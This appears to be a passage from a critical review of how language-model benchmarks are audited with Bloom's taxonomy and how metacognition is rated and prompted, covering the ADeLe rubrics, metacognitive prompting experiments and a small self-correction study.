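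The paper also seems to swap the names of two benchmark groups. Its list of datasets puts MMLU under "broad-domain evaluations" and CommonsenseQA under "commonsense reasoning", but its detailed table of indices has them the other way round. The group averages use the swapped names, so the paper presents commonsense reasoning as one of the two most balanced areas, with an average Simpson index of 0.776. That figure is the average for the group containing MMLU, while the group containing CommonsenseQA averages 0.670.

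The audit by Zhang and colleagues is therefore weak evidence for a general skew towards the lowest Bloom levels. Such a skew is plausible for benchmarks that mostly test factual knowledge. For mathematics, Zhang and colleagues give conflicting descriptions, and the earlier audit points to applying and analyzing.

### What later papers took from the audits

Elenjical and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues as evidence that GLUE, SuperGLUE and LexGLUE mostly test recall and basic comprehension. But none of these collections is among the 23 benchmarks in that audit or the 43 tasks in the earlier one. Huber and Niklaus mention GLUE and SuperGLUE only as benchmarks on which LLMs already rank highly. Their list of benchmarks that companies report includes BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions from SuperGLUE, but they did not label it. No published audit seems to assign Bloom levels to the GLUE family.

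GLUE stands for General Language Understanding Evaluation, and its creators presented it as a way to evaluate "general-purpose language understanding technologies", according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). Understanding in that phrase covers almost anything a reader might do with a text, whereas Bloom's Understand is one of six processes, so the names of these collections may mislead readers into assuming that they test only that level. *SuperGLUE* (2019) lists both understanding and reasoning about English texts among the requirements for its tasks. Its designers also excluded tasks that require specialist knowledge, so it is unlikely to test mostly factual recall.

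A rough comparison is still possible because some of the GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks listed in *SSMLoRA* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning, resemble tasks in Huber and Niklaus's audit.

| GLUE or SuperGLUE task | Similar task in the audit | People's label | Models' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out what a pronoun refers to (WSC) | Resolve an ambiguous pronoun | Understand | 3 Understand, 1 Analyze |
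| Answer questions about a passage (BoolQ, MultiRC) | DROP | Understand | 4 Remember |
| Decide whether one text follows from another (RTE, MNLI) | Decide whether an argument follows from some statements | Analyze | 2 Analyze, 2 Evaluate |
| Choose the likelier cause or effect (COPA) | Answer a causal question about a story | Analyze | 3 Analyze, 1 Evaluate |

The matches are loose: arguments in the audit's task, for example, can be much more intricate than the sentence pairs in RTE. But the comparison suggests that an audit of the GLUE family would find plenty of understanding and some analysis. Elenjical and colleagues might be right about many of the tasks, but the audit they cite doesn't establish it.

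The same audit fits poorly with their recommendation to use GSM8K, MBPP and CRUXEval instead, which they base on these benchmarks' closeness to metacognitive knowledge. Zhang and colleagues did label these three, and found little metacognitive knowledge in any benchmark. By Simpson's index, the three are among the four least balanced of the 23. They also belong to the mathematics and code groups, where Zhang and colleagues write that remembering and understanding dominate. Anyone who rejects GLUE for that reason should reject these benchmarks too.

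Elenjical and colleagues also cite the audit as evidence that MMLU skews towards low-level skills. But Zhang and colleagues place the group that includes MMLU in the top right of their chart, where both cognitive level and knowledge level are high.

The earlier audit has also been cited inaccurately. *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) cites it as showing that existing evaluations mostly target Remember and Understand, with little coverage of Evaluate and Create. The labels assigned by people do show little coverage of Evaluate and Create, but they place only 12 of the 43 tasks at Remember or Understand. Zhang and colleagues themselves cite the audit as showing a marked deficit in analytical tasks, although Analyze is the largest category.

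A difference in terminology may explain some of this. Huber and Niklaus use "lower-order" for Remember, Understand and Apply together, which cover 27 of the 43 tasks, so most of the tasks are lower-order in that sense. The claim becomes false if a later author leaves out Apply, the largest of the three.

Readers may also confuse which levels benchmarks cover with how well models perform at each level. *DepthCharge* (Sheppert, 2026) describes what appears to be the same audit, but credits it to other authors, and reports its finding that models do better at the lower levels. This finding is about performance, and it is fragile. GPT-4 averaged 99% on Remember, 89% on Understand, 93% on Apply and 76% on Analyze, but the Remember figure comes from the single object-counting task. GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 also all did better on Apply than on Understand, which is the lower level.

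Some of the underlying scores are hard to believe. Claude 3 scored 1.2% on deciding whether sentences about sports are plausible, where guessing would give about 50%. That suggests a problem with the format of its answers or with the grading, which Huber and Niklaus automated with Llama 3. They checked only a small subset by hand and found no errors in it. Higher Bloom levels are not always harder for models. Chen and colleagues wrote questions at four levels about the same scenarios in teaching, dietetics and caregiving, and found that models sometimes did better on Analyze than on Remember.

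### How a reasoning question can become recall

Even an accurate audit would miss that the process a question requires depends partly on who is answering it. One GSM8K problem asks how much Weng earned for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour. A child who has never seen it has to convert the minutes into a fraction of an hour and multiply. A model that saw the problem and its solution during training may be able to retrieve "$10" without calculating. Both audits would label the problem by its wording, but for that model it could be a Remember question.

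This is a practical concern because many benchmarks are public, and developers train models on huge amounts of internet text. *BloomAPR* (Ma, 2025) examines the problem for systems that use LLMs to fix bugs in programs. The standard tests for these systems, Defects4J and SWE-bench, use fixed collections of bugs that may overlap with the training data. Ma therefore altered the programs in several ways and assigned the tests to different Bloom levels.

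In one test, Ma changed the names of identifiers, such as variables, which does not change what a program does. A performance score that Ma calls PP dropped to between 22% and 58% when unrelated strings of characters replaced the names, and to between 28% and 56% when the names were rephrased. If the rephrased names were still meaningful, losing names that make a program easier to understand, such as "total_price", cannot explain all of the drop, and familiarity with the original programs becomes a more likely cause.

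Sheppert reports that the systems in BloomAPR scored 81% at the Remember level, where memorised patterns help, and 43% at the Apply level, where the bugs vary slightly. These second-hand figures need some caution because Sheppert credits BloomAPR to the wrong authors. If they are right, and the two sets of bugs are otherwise comparable, the success rate falls by almost half when familiar bugs change slightly. A developer who saw only the 81% would overestimate how well the systems could repair new bugs.

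Memorisation also changes how much self-regulation a question requires. Suppose a model has memorised that 10 March 2028 falls 19 days after 20 February. It can answer a question about that interval correctly without monitoring anything. If the evaluator changes the year to 2027, the correct answer becomes 18, and the model has to detect that the memorised answer may not apply and work out the new one. A model that had never seen the original question would have no memorised answer to override, although the wording and the Bloom label would be the same for both models.

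## Ratings of how much self-monitoring a question demands

An evaluator can rate each question on several graded scales, some of them for metacognition, instead of giving it a single Bloom label. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) did this for 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and tested 15 language models on them. They called the rated collection ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". They published a revised version of the paper in *Nature* (2026) under the same title.

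ADeLe has 18 rubrics. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover knowledge of fields such as the natural sciences. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to finish it, both of which can make it harder without requiring more of any ability. Each rubric runs from level 0 (no demand) to level 5+, with three example tasks per level. Each question is rated separately on every rubric, so it can be at level 4 for understanding other people's minds and level 0 for working with numbers. A separate figure records how hard the answer is to guess, such as 75% for a question with four options.

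### Three rubrics for metacognition

Three of the 18 rubrics come under the heading "Metacognition and Critical Thinking":

- Critical Thinking Processes rates how far a question requires someone to "monitor or regulate multiple thought processes".
- Calibrating Knowns and Unknowns rates how hard it is to "accurately evaluate whether they know or don't know something".
- Identifying Relevant Information rates how hard it is to "recognize what information helps solve the task or does not".

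The table condenses the levels and gives one of the examples that Zhou and colleagues attach to each.

| Level | Critical Thinking Processes | Calibrating Knowns and Unknowns | Identifying Relevant Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No analysis: recognise a familiar face | Obvious at once whether one knows: the colour of the daytime sky | Nothing to filter: the capital of France |
| 1 | Recall or recognition: match "big" with "large" | Very clear boundary: do a sum and say whether it went well | Minimal filtering: count John's apples, ignoring his oranges |
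| 2 | Comprehension or application: count the unit cubes in a 2 × 2 × 2 cube | Some effort: say something that indicates your level of Estonian | Some irrelevant details: add up the fruit on a shopping list that includes bread |
| 3 | Analysis or synthesis: find possible biases in a news article | Moderate effort: solve a simple Sudoku | Distractors or unstated information: find a park's planned features in a long article |
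| 4 | Evaluation or creation: design a study of two teaching methods | Blurry boundary: decide which diagnoses one can rule out for a feverish patient | Many possible interpretations: work out which of six people are liars |
| 5+ | Scrutiny of arguments and of one's own biases: assess a complex court case | Extremely unclear boundary: estimate the chance of winning a poker hand | Mostly misleading or missing information: solve a cryptic crossword clue |

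The Critical Thinking rubric largely follows Bloom's taxonomy, from recall at level 1 to evaluation and creation at level 4. Its overall description mentions monitoring, but levels 0 to 3 do not. Someone looking for biases in a news article, for example, is examining the journalist's thinking rather than their own. Only level 4 requires people to stay aware of their own "thinking processes and potential biases". A rating of 3 therefore means that a question requires analysis, but not necessarily self-monitoring.

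Calibrating Knowns and Unknowns is the closest of the three to monitoring, but it combines two properties. In the level 1 example, the response is good if the person correctly says whether their sum is right. This tests monitoring directly, because someone can get the arithmetic wrong and still pass. The level 3 Sudoku requires only a correctly completed grid. Zhou and colleagues rate it higher because the solver has to keep track of which numbers are certain. The level therefore reflects how hard it would be to judge one's own knowledge, even if the answer doesn't have to include that judgement.

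The lower levels of Identifying Relevant Information mostly require careful reading. Level 4 comes closer to requiring control, since the solver must often "reassess their understanding and adjust their approach". But a solver may be able to avoid this. In the example with six people, each person either always lies or always tells the truth, so a solver could test all 64 combinations in order without changing its approach.

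### How GPT-4o applied the rubrics

Zhou and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate every question, because paying people to do it would have been expensive. This produced 289,944 ratings. To check them, five people rated a sample and then agreed on consensus ratings. The team measured agreement with the r_WG index, which compares the spread of the ratings with the spread expected from random ratings. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers generally treat 0.7 as good. Agreement averaged 0.83 among the five people and 0.86 between GPT-4o and their consensus.

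Raters can reach these values despite many small disagreements. In the usual form of the index, two raters who always differ by one level on a six-level scale would score about 0.83 (their ratings have a variance of 0.5 and random ratings have a variance of about 2.92, so the score is 1 − 0.5/2.92). For each rubric, Zhou and colleagues published a grid comparing GPT-4o's ratings with the consensus on 50 questions. The counts imply that the two matched exactly on at most 24 questions for Calibrating Knowns and Unknowns, 25 for Identifying Relevant Information and 30 for Critical Thinking Processes. The ratings can probably separate very easy questions from very hard ones, but a difference between 3 and 4 on a single question means little.

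One of the larger disagreements concerns a physics question. A ball rolls in a horizontal circle on the inside of a cone, and the solver has to choose which of ten statements describes the normal force, the push of the surface on the ball. If we ignore friction and assume that the cone stands on its point, the vertical part of this push alone must equal the ball's weight, mg, so the whole push must be greater than mg. The expected answer is presumably "greater than mg always".

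The question seems to belong at level 2 on Critical Thinking Processes if balancing forces on a cone is a familiar use of a known idea, and at level 3 if the use is new. It seems to belong at level 3 on Identifying Relevant Information, because it doesn't state the principle needed and some of the options are redundant. For example, the force equals the weight in two options and is less than the weight in two others.

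For Calibrating Knowns and Unknowns, the human consensus was 2 and GPT-4o's rating was 4, and both are defensible. Someone who works through the forces can be fairly sure of the answer, but someone who remembers that a block on a slope presses on it with less than its full weight may be just as sure of the wrong one. Another option, that the force does not depend on the cone's material, is also true without friction, so even a good physicist might hesitate. GPT-4o got the question wrong, and its higher rating may have been accurate for a solver like itself.

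This is a general difficulty with rating a question for "the respondent". A question asking for the name of Taylor Swift's maternal grandmother is a level 0 example on the same rubric, presumably because most people realise immediately that they don't know it. A language model that tends to produce a plausible name might be much worse at detecting that it lacks the answer.

### Which benchmarks score high

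Zhou and colleagues also rated twelve benchmarks that researchers have cited as evidence that language models can or cannot reason. These seven cover most of the range:

| Benchmark | Content | Metacognition levels | Other main demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | Elementary word problems | About 1 | Mostly about 1 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | Low | Low reasoning, elementary knowledge |
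| MATH500 | 500 problems from MATH | 2–3 | Reasoning 2–3, knowledge of mathematics |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level questions in hundreds of disciplines | About 3 | Reasoning about 3, deep specialist knowledge |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | Varied tasks, including error finding | 3–4 | Reasoning 3–4, long and unusual questions |
| RIMO-N | Olympiad problems with numerical answers | 3–4 | Reasoning about 4, advanced mathematics |
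| USAMO 2025 | Six olympiad problems that require proofs | About 4 | Reasoning 4–5, knowledge of mathematics 4–5 |

GSM8K's low ratings cast doubt on Elenjical and colleagues' recommendation of it as a better test of metacognition than GLUE. They don't show that GLUE is any better, since it is not among the twelve benchmarks rated. The Date Arithmetic benchmark also has low demands throughout, and one of the level 1 examples for Critical Thinking Processes asks what the time was five years and six months before January 1956. The question about 10 March 2028 would probably get a similar rating.

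Zhou and colleagues use these profiles to judge the sensitivity and specificity of benchmarks. A benchmark is sensitive if its questions cover a wide range of levels of the ability it is supposed to measure, and specific if they don't also require other abilities. Several benchmarks of reasoning about time, including TimeQA, cover too narrow a range to be sensitive. A set of Chinese civil service exam questions is meant to test logical reasoning but lacks specificity, because it also requires considerable ability in most of the other areas.

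The greater problem with using these benchmarks to study metacognition is that they don't isolate it. In the table, benchmarks that demand more metacognition also demand more reasoning and often more specialist knowledge. A model that fails a USAMO problem may have overlooked a gap in its own proof, or it may not have known enough mathematics to start one. Across the whole ADeLe collection, the metacognition ratings also correlate strongly with ratings for abstraction and learning. Existing benchmarks contain few questions that are high on one of two correlated demands and low on the other, but Zhou and colleagues point out that such questions could still be written, so the correlation does not make the two demands the same.

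The RIMO benchmark has two versions. RIMO-N asks for a number, while RIMO-P asks for a proof that must be correct at every step. Models do worse on RIMO-P, which its creators attributed to weak mathematical reasoning. According to Zhou and colleagues, RIMO-P demands only slightly more reasoning than RIMO-N, but the demands for critical thinking, finding relevant information, comprehension and especially written expression rise more. The grading method also changes. Because so much differs between the versions, attributing the drop to metacognition is no safer than attributing it to reasoning.

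To study one demand at a time, the team selected questions on which no other demand had a higher level. For Calibrating Knowns and Unknowns, this left 2,867 questions, of which 2,630 (92%) were at level 3 or 4 and only 22 were at level 1. The selection method partly explains this, because few questions are at level 1 or below on every demand. Still, it leaves few questions for testing whether a model recognises when it has no reason to doubt itself.

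### What the ratings predict

Ratings are more useful if they predict which questions a model will get right. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical predictor on the 18 ratings and the figure for guessing. They measured its accuracy with AUROC, the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen question the model got right a better chance of success than one it got wrong. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

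The average was 0.84 when the predictor had seen other questions from the same benchmarks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the question did equally well on familiar benchmarks, but fell to 0.69 on new ones. So the ratings capture information about questions that still helps predict success on unfamiliar material.

Zhou and colleagues also tested simpler predictors on familiar benchmarks:

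| Information given to the predictor | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| All 18 ratings and the figure for guessing | 0.84 |
| Only unusualness, length and guessing | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o's rating of overall difficulty, from 1 to 5 | 0.73 |
| Bloom level | 0.66 |

The Bloom level did worse than the 19 numbers, which isn't surprising because it is only one label, but it also did worse than a single difficulty rating. Three features that do not measure any cognitive ability did better than the difficulty rating. A benchmark score can therefore depend heavily on how familiar the questions are, how long they take and how many options they offer.

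Calibrating Knowns and Unknowns was the most important predictor on average, while Identifying Relevant Information came sixth and Critical Thinking Processes fifteenth out of 19. A simple explanation is that people and models tend to get a question wrong when it is hard to tell whether one knows the answer, as with the ball in the cone. GPT-4o's rating could then predict failure even if monitoring played no part in the failure, so the ranking doesn't show that models succeed on benchmarks largely by knowing what they know.

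The same problem affects the "ability" scores that Zhou and colleagues calculate for each model. They plot the model's success rate against the level of a demand, fit a curve, and take the level at which the model gets half the questions right. A model with an ability of 4 on Calibrating Knowns and Unknowns should answer about half of the level 4 questions correctly, but the score doesn't measure whether it can predict which half. A well-calibrated model and one that assigns full confidence to every answer would have the same ability score if they got the same questions right.

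*ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft, one of the institutions involved, presents the method as a way to link performance to a model's specific strengths and weaknesses. That is reasonable for mathematical knowledge, which a model needs in order to answer, but accuracy has no such link to calibration. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless interpret high accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, as a sign of expert knowledge and better confidence calibration. Accuracy depends only on which options a model picks, so a model can get 80% right and still be badly calibrated if it claims to be certain every time.

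Jiang Chen used these three scales in an undergraduate thesis, *Metacognition and critical thinking* (2024), before joining the ADeLe team. GPT-4 rated questions from BIG-bench tasks that were chosen because they seemed to involve metacognition, and from tasks in another collection, HELM, that were chosen for contrast because they did not. Jiang Chen then tested how well the ratings predicted the success of various models, and compared the three scales with a single combined metacognition scale and with a scale of general difficulty.

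This is a good design for the purpose, because the general scale should do just as well if the ratings measure only difficulty, while ratings of something specific to metacognition should be most useful on tasks that involve it. Jiang Chen found that three separate scales predicted success better than the combined one, which suggests that the scales carry different information. The thesis also concludes that many models lack metacognitive abilities and that larger ones show some signs of them. That conclusion has the same weakness as ADeLe's ability scores, since larger models also know more and reason better. To test monitoring, the ratings would have to predict both how many answers a model gets right and how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

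### What the wording of a question leaves out

Even a perfect rating of a question's wording would miss much of the protocol. In the level 1 example with the sum, the question includes the request to judge one's own work, so a rater can take it into account. But the relevant rule is often outside the question. If an evaluator starts to accept blanks and penalise wrong answers on the question about the ball, the model benefits more from monitoring its uncertainty, but a rater has no reason to change the rating because the wording is the same. The same applies if the evaluator lets the model revise its answer.

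The wording also leaves out what a particular model does with the question. One way to find out is to label the model's reasoning trace, the steps it writes down before answering, by giving each step its own Bloom level. The date question as a whole belongs under Apply, but two models could answer it with these traces:

| Step | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recalls that February has 28 days (Remember) | Recalls that 2028 is a leap year (Remember) |
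| 2 | Counts 18 days (Apply) | Counts 19 days (Apply) |
| 3 | Asks whether the 28 days are right for 2028 (Evaluate) | Answers 19 |
| 4 | Recalls the leap-year rule (Remember) | |
| 5 | Counts again and answers 19 (Apply) | |

Both models get the same score on the question, but only A's trace contains a correction. Labelling the steps can also show when a question meant to test reasoning has come to test recall, because a model that has memorised the answer may write it down without counting. Neither difference would change the question's rating.

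The labels still need careful interpretation. For each Evaluate step, an evaluator would also have to record whether the model was checking its own work. A model may write "let me check" and then repeat its answer without checking anything. Counting Evaluate steps can also reward indiscriminate checking. A model that rechecks all 20 steps of a calculation will have a higher count than one that rechecks only the step it got wrong, although the second model better judged where its mistake was.

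## Prompting experiments repeated across benchmarks

Researchers also study metacognition by giving a model the same questions with and without instructions to reflect. They credit any improvement to the reflection, but the result can depend heavily on the questions. When Elenjical and colleagues told one model to plan, monitor and evaluate its work, its score fell by 11 points on one benchmark and rose by 15 on another.

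### Gains on language-understanding tasks

In a 2024 computational linguistics conference paper, Wang and Zhao tested metacognitive prompting on Llama 2, PaLM 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their prompt has the model work through five stages in a single response, from interpreting the text to rating its confidence. They compared it with two simpler prompts. The first, a form of chain-of-thought prompting, added "Let's think step by step" to the question to get the model to write out its reasoning. The second, plan-and-solve, asked the model to make a plan and carry it out.

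The five-stage prompt had the best average score on all ten datasets. These five show the range of the gains, averaged over the four models:

| Task | Chain of thought | Plan-and-solve | Five stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 91.2 | 91.6 | 92.6 |
| Answer yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 86.3 | 87.1 | 89.0 |
| Draw inferences from clinical notes (MedNLI) | 67.1 | 68.0 | 70.9 |
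| Find unfair terms in contracts (UNFAIR-ToS) | 48.8 | 51.0 | 55.8 |
| Assign topics to European Union laws (EUR-LEX) | 29.9 | 31.8 | 35.6 |

The large gains that Wang and Zhao emphasize were on legal tasks, which had the most room for improvement. The five-stage prompt closed 20% of the gap between the chain-of-thought score and a perfect score on BoolQ, but only 8% on the legal benchmark EUR-LEX. Where the prompt helps most therefore depends on how the gain is measured. Wang and Zhao also reported the best result from several runs, which tends to overstate scores.

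Reassessment sometimes made answers worse. In one example, the model was asked whether "excite" has the same meaning in a sentence about neurons and a sentence about fireworks. It first answered, correctly, that the meanings differ. On reassessment, it wrote that both sentences involve triggering a reaction, changed its answer, and gave its confidence as 90%. Wang and Zhao call this overthinking and found such errors mostly on straightforward tasks, but they did not count how often reassessment corrected wrong judgements or overturned right ones.

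The confidence ratings were poor at identifying errors. Across all models and datasets, 55.6% of answers were right with high confidence (above 75%), 32.5% were wrong with high confidence, 6.8% were wrong with low confidence, and 5.1% were right with low confidence. Wang and Zhao take the 55.6% as a sign of self-awareness, but a model that always claimed high confidence would have scored 60.7% on that measure, because that was the overall share of right answers. The models gave low confidence to only about 17% of their wrong answers (6.8% out of 39.3%).

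### One prompt on six benchmarks

Elenjical and colleagues wrote a prompt that follows Ann Brown's stages of planning, monitoring and evaluation, and named it after her. They compared it with a plain prompt, a chain-of-thought prompt and a version of the five-stage prompt on two models, each with about eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Qwen3-8B writes a reasoning trace before it answers, while Llama-3-8B was not trained to do so.

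Three of the six benchmarks are GSM8K, AIME and a test the paper calls CorrectBench. The other three are CRUXEval-O, in which the model predicts the output of a short program; MBPP, in which it writes a short program; and TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Benchmark | Llama: Brown | Llama: plain | Llama: chain of thought | Llama: five stages | Qwen: Brown | Qwen: plain | Qwen: chain of thought | Qwen: five stages |
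|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 69.55 | 80.71 | 77.98 | 74.26 | 91.65 | 91.72 | 90.89 | 88.38 |
| CRUXEval-O | 5.12 | 5.25 | 25.62 | 3.38 | 55.88 | 55.50 | 55.75 | 56.50 |
| MBPP | 66.51 | 64.64 | 69.79 | 67.92 | 79.39 | 74.94 | 85.25 | 73.07 |
| TruthfulQA | 51.16 | 49.57 | 49.82 | 49.20 | 50.67 | 49.94 | 50.06 | 53.00 |
| "CorrectBench" | 68.14 | 52.91 | 75.02 | 74.86 | 82.56 | 79.03 | 82.15 | 82.56 |
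| AIME | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 5.89 | 4.82 | 4.93 | 5.57 |

Whether the Brown prompt appears to help Llama depends on the benchmark and the comparison prompt. It appears harmful on GSM8K, but very helpful on CorrectBench if compared only with the plain prompt. Chain of thought did better still on CorrectBench without separate phases for planning, monitoring and evaluation, so most of the Brown prompt's advantage over the plain prompt there could come from making Llama write out some reasoning before it answers.

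The Brown prompt came first or second for Qwen on every benchmark, as Elenjical and colleagues point out, but many of the differences are tiny. On CRUXEval-O, all four prompts scored within one point of each other. The AIME scores all fit whole numbers of correct answers out of 933, which would make the Brown prompt's best result 55 problems against 45 for the plain prompt. Chance could easily produce that gap. On MBPP, where the differences are larger, chain of thought beat the Brown prompt by almost six points.

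They attribute Llama's losses to cognitive overload, arguing that the phases distract a model that has no training in long reasoning. This is plausible for GSM8K, where the score fell as the prompts became more elaborate, but it doesn't explain CRUXEval-O, where the plain prompt did as badly as the Brown prompt. Scores near 5% might instead come from wrongly formatted answers, since the prompts require a final statement in a fixed form.

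The prompts also changed from one benchmark to the next. With the Brown prompt for GSM8K, the model must classify the problem, predict what kind of number the answer will be, and check the result against the prediction. The CRUXEval-O version has only three short instructions. In Wang and Zhao's original five-stage prompt, the model must make a preliminary judgement and then reassess it, but in the GSM8K version of this prompt, it must re-evaluate its assumptions before it computes anything. That version includes no instruction to check the solution, so its low GSM8K score is weak evidence against the original method.

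A different prompting method shows how a verdict can reverse even when the problems hardly change. Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos (2024), in *BloomWise*, wrote a prompt for each of the six Bloom levels, had models solve every mathematics problem with all six, and took the most common answer. They also tested GSM-hard, which replaces the small numbers in GSM8K with larger ones. The averages for four models were:

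| Method | GSM8K | GSM-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Six Bloom prompts and a vote | 94.2 | 51.1 |
| Chain of thought | 90.6 | 46.7 |
| Writing a program to compute the answer | 80.2 | 61.5 |

GSM-hard uses larger numbers than GSM8K, which makes the arithmetic harder without changing the reasoning or the Bloom level. A program does arithmetic reliably, so whether six rounds of reflection score better or worse than using a program depends on the benchmark.

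The vote may also explain much of the method's advantage over chain of thought, because taking the most common of several answers often improves accuracy whatever the prompts. Higher Bloom levels did not help by themselves, since all four models did better with the Apply prompt than with the higher-level Create prompt.

### What the "CorrectBench" score measures

CorrectBench should be the best evidence for the Brown prompt, because it is supposed to test error correction directly. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of that name, which compares methods of self-correction on questions from seven datasets. But Elenjical and colleagues instead cite the 2019 paper that introduced CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Their prompt calls the model an expert in commonsense reasoning. It then gives a question,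 the options and an answer that the model supposedly chose earlier, and asks for a review.

The scores also suggest that the questions came from CommonsenseQA. All seven distinct CorrectBench scores in the main results match whole numbers of correct answers out of 1,221, the size of CommonsenseQA's development set. For example, 832 correct answers would give 68.14%. The benchmark by Tie and colleagues includes only 300 CommonsenseQA questions, of which they sampled about 100 for their tests, and no whole number out of 300 gives that score. Elenjical and colleagues almost certainly used the full development set and added a previous answer to each question.

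Their best candidate for a test of regulation is therefore a set of ordinary commonsense questions with a request to review an answer. In the audit they cite to criticize GLUE, most such questions fall at the lowest levels of Bloom's taxonomy, so if the test does measure regulation, it does so because of the request to review.

Elenjical and colleagues do not state where the previous answers came from. They might be the model's own first attempts or answers the researchers supplied, and the final score means something different in each case. If 832 of the previous answers were right, Llama could have scored 68.14% by repeating every previous answer. If only 632 were right, it could have reached the same score by correcting 200 errors and leaving every right answer unchanged. It would be useful to report how many wrong answers the model fixed and how many right answers it changed.

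The prompts also give different advice about changing an answer. Only the Brown prompt tells the model to start a review if it has "a clear reason to doubt" the previous answer, and to keep that answer unless another option is clearly better. The plain prompt tells the model to review its reasoning critically and correct the previous answer if it is wrong. A model that changes its answers less often will score higher if most of the previous answers are right, and lower if most are wrong, even if it gets no better at identifying the wrong ones. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of the three phases and this advice.

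Elenjical and colleagues justify their Brown prompt mainly on the grounds that it rests on an established psychological theory, and they describe the older five-stage prompt as ad hoc. On the benchmark closest to their purpose, however, Qwen answered 1,008 questions correctly (82.56%) with each prompt, and Llama scored almost seven points higher with the five-stage prompt.

### A limit on the length of answers

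Elenjical and colleagues stopped every response after 2,048 tokens (words or word fragments), which is very little for Qwen. In *OptimalThinkingBench*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) let the same model write at length. The model averaged 13,858 tokens, almost seven times that limit, on a set of logic puzzles and competition mathematics, and got 47.7% of the set right. Even on simple questions, it used 1,588 tokens for its reasoning alone.

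Qwen's AIME scores of 5 or 6% may therefore mostly reflect how many problems it could finish before the cut-off. If so, a prompt could raise the score by making the model reach an answer sooner, without improving its planning or checking. The limit probably matters less on GSM8K. *DyCon* (2026) reports that models depend much less on extended reasoning there than they do on hard problems.

Results from these two 8B models do not describe current frontier models, which are far more capable and often reason at great length. A long list of instructions that confuses Llama-3-8B might have no effect on a frontier model or duplicate checks it already makes. Testing whether the Brown prompt helps such a model would require repeating the experiment with a much higher limit.

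### Twelve corrected errors

The best-known claim from this work is that the Brown prompt led to three times as many successful self-corrections. In the study behind this claim, volunteers compared 580 pairs of Qwen's responses to GSM8K and CorrectBench questions. Each pair contained one response to the Brown prompt and one to another prompt, and the volunteers did not know which was which. When a response contained an initial error, they recorded whether the model noticed it, diagnosed it and improved its answer.

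The last column gives exact 95% confidence intervals, which are the ranges of underlying correction rates that fit the data reasonably well.

| Prompt | Errors | Model noticed | Model diagnosed | Model improved answer | Interval for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | 24 | 15 | 14 | 12 (50%) | 29–71% |
| Chain of thought | 12 | 7 | 4 | 3 (25%) | 5–57% |
| "Zero-shot" | 11 | 7 | 3 | 3 (27%) | 6–61% |
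| Plain | 20 | 8 | 5 | 1 (5%) | 0–25% |
| All except Brown | 43 | 22 | 12 | 7 (16%) | 7–31% |

The threefold gain is the difference between 12 improvements out of 24 errors and 7 out of 43. If the underlying rates were equal, a difference at least this large would occur only about 0.5% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. But the plain prompt accounts for almost half of the 43 errors and only one of the improvements. The probability is 28% when the comparison is with chain of thought alone, and about 14% when it is with chain of thought and the "zero-shot" prompt combined (6 improvements out of 23 errors). The study is good evidence that Qwen visibly corrects itself more often with the Brown prompt than with the plain one, but it is too small to show an advantage over ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

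The error counts also look too low. In the automatic tests, Qwen with the Brown prompt got about 8% of GSM8K questions and 17% of CorrectBench questions wrong, so any mixture of the two should contain at least 48 wrong final answers in 580 responses, even after successful corrections. The volunteers recorded only 24 errors before correction. They may have missed many mistakes, or the sample may have been unusually easy. Missed mistakes are a particular problem because volunteers can find an error more easily when the model points it out.

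The volunteers also judged which response they trusted more and which showed more self-awareness. Excluding ties, they preferred the Brown prompt about 84% of the time on both measures. These preferences are relevant to how people react to a model, but responses rate higher on self-awareness when they include explicit self-monitoring, which the Brown prompt tells the model to write down. The volunteers did not see the prompts' names, but they could still see phases called planning, monitoring and evaluation.

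The study did not include the five-stage prompt, so it could not test whether a prompt based on Brown's theory corrects errors better than the earlier metacognitive prompt. That was the first question Elenjical and colleagues set out to answer.

### Letting the model choose between fast and slow

Elenjical and colleagues also tested their controller, in which the model labels each question "FAST" or "SLOW". Questions labeled "FAST" get the plain prompt, and those labeled "SLOW" get the Brown prompt. This tests control more directly than comparing prompts does, because the model has to decide whether a question needs more thought.

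| Benchmark | Llama with controller | Change from always using Brown | Qwen with controller | Change from always using Brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 69.55 | 0 | 91.57 | −0.08 |
| CRUXEval-O | 11.25 | +6.13 | 57.88 | +2.00 |
| MBPP | 66.51 | 0 | 75.88 | −3.51 |
| TruthfulQA | 49.75 | −1.41 | 51.16 | +0.49 |
| "CorrectBench" | 57.34 | −10.80 | 82.56 | 0 |
| AIME | 1.29 | 0 | 5.89 | 0 |

Elenjical and colleagues blame the failures on the controller sending difficult questions down the fast path because they looked simple. That fits Llama's large drop on CorrectBench. But on GSM8K, Llama scores the same with and without the controller, whether the slow path is chain of thought or the five-stage prompt. Most likely, the controller labelled every GSM8K question "SLOW". Llama did 11 points better with the plain prompt, so using the fast path more often would probably have helped.

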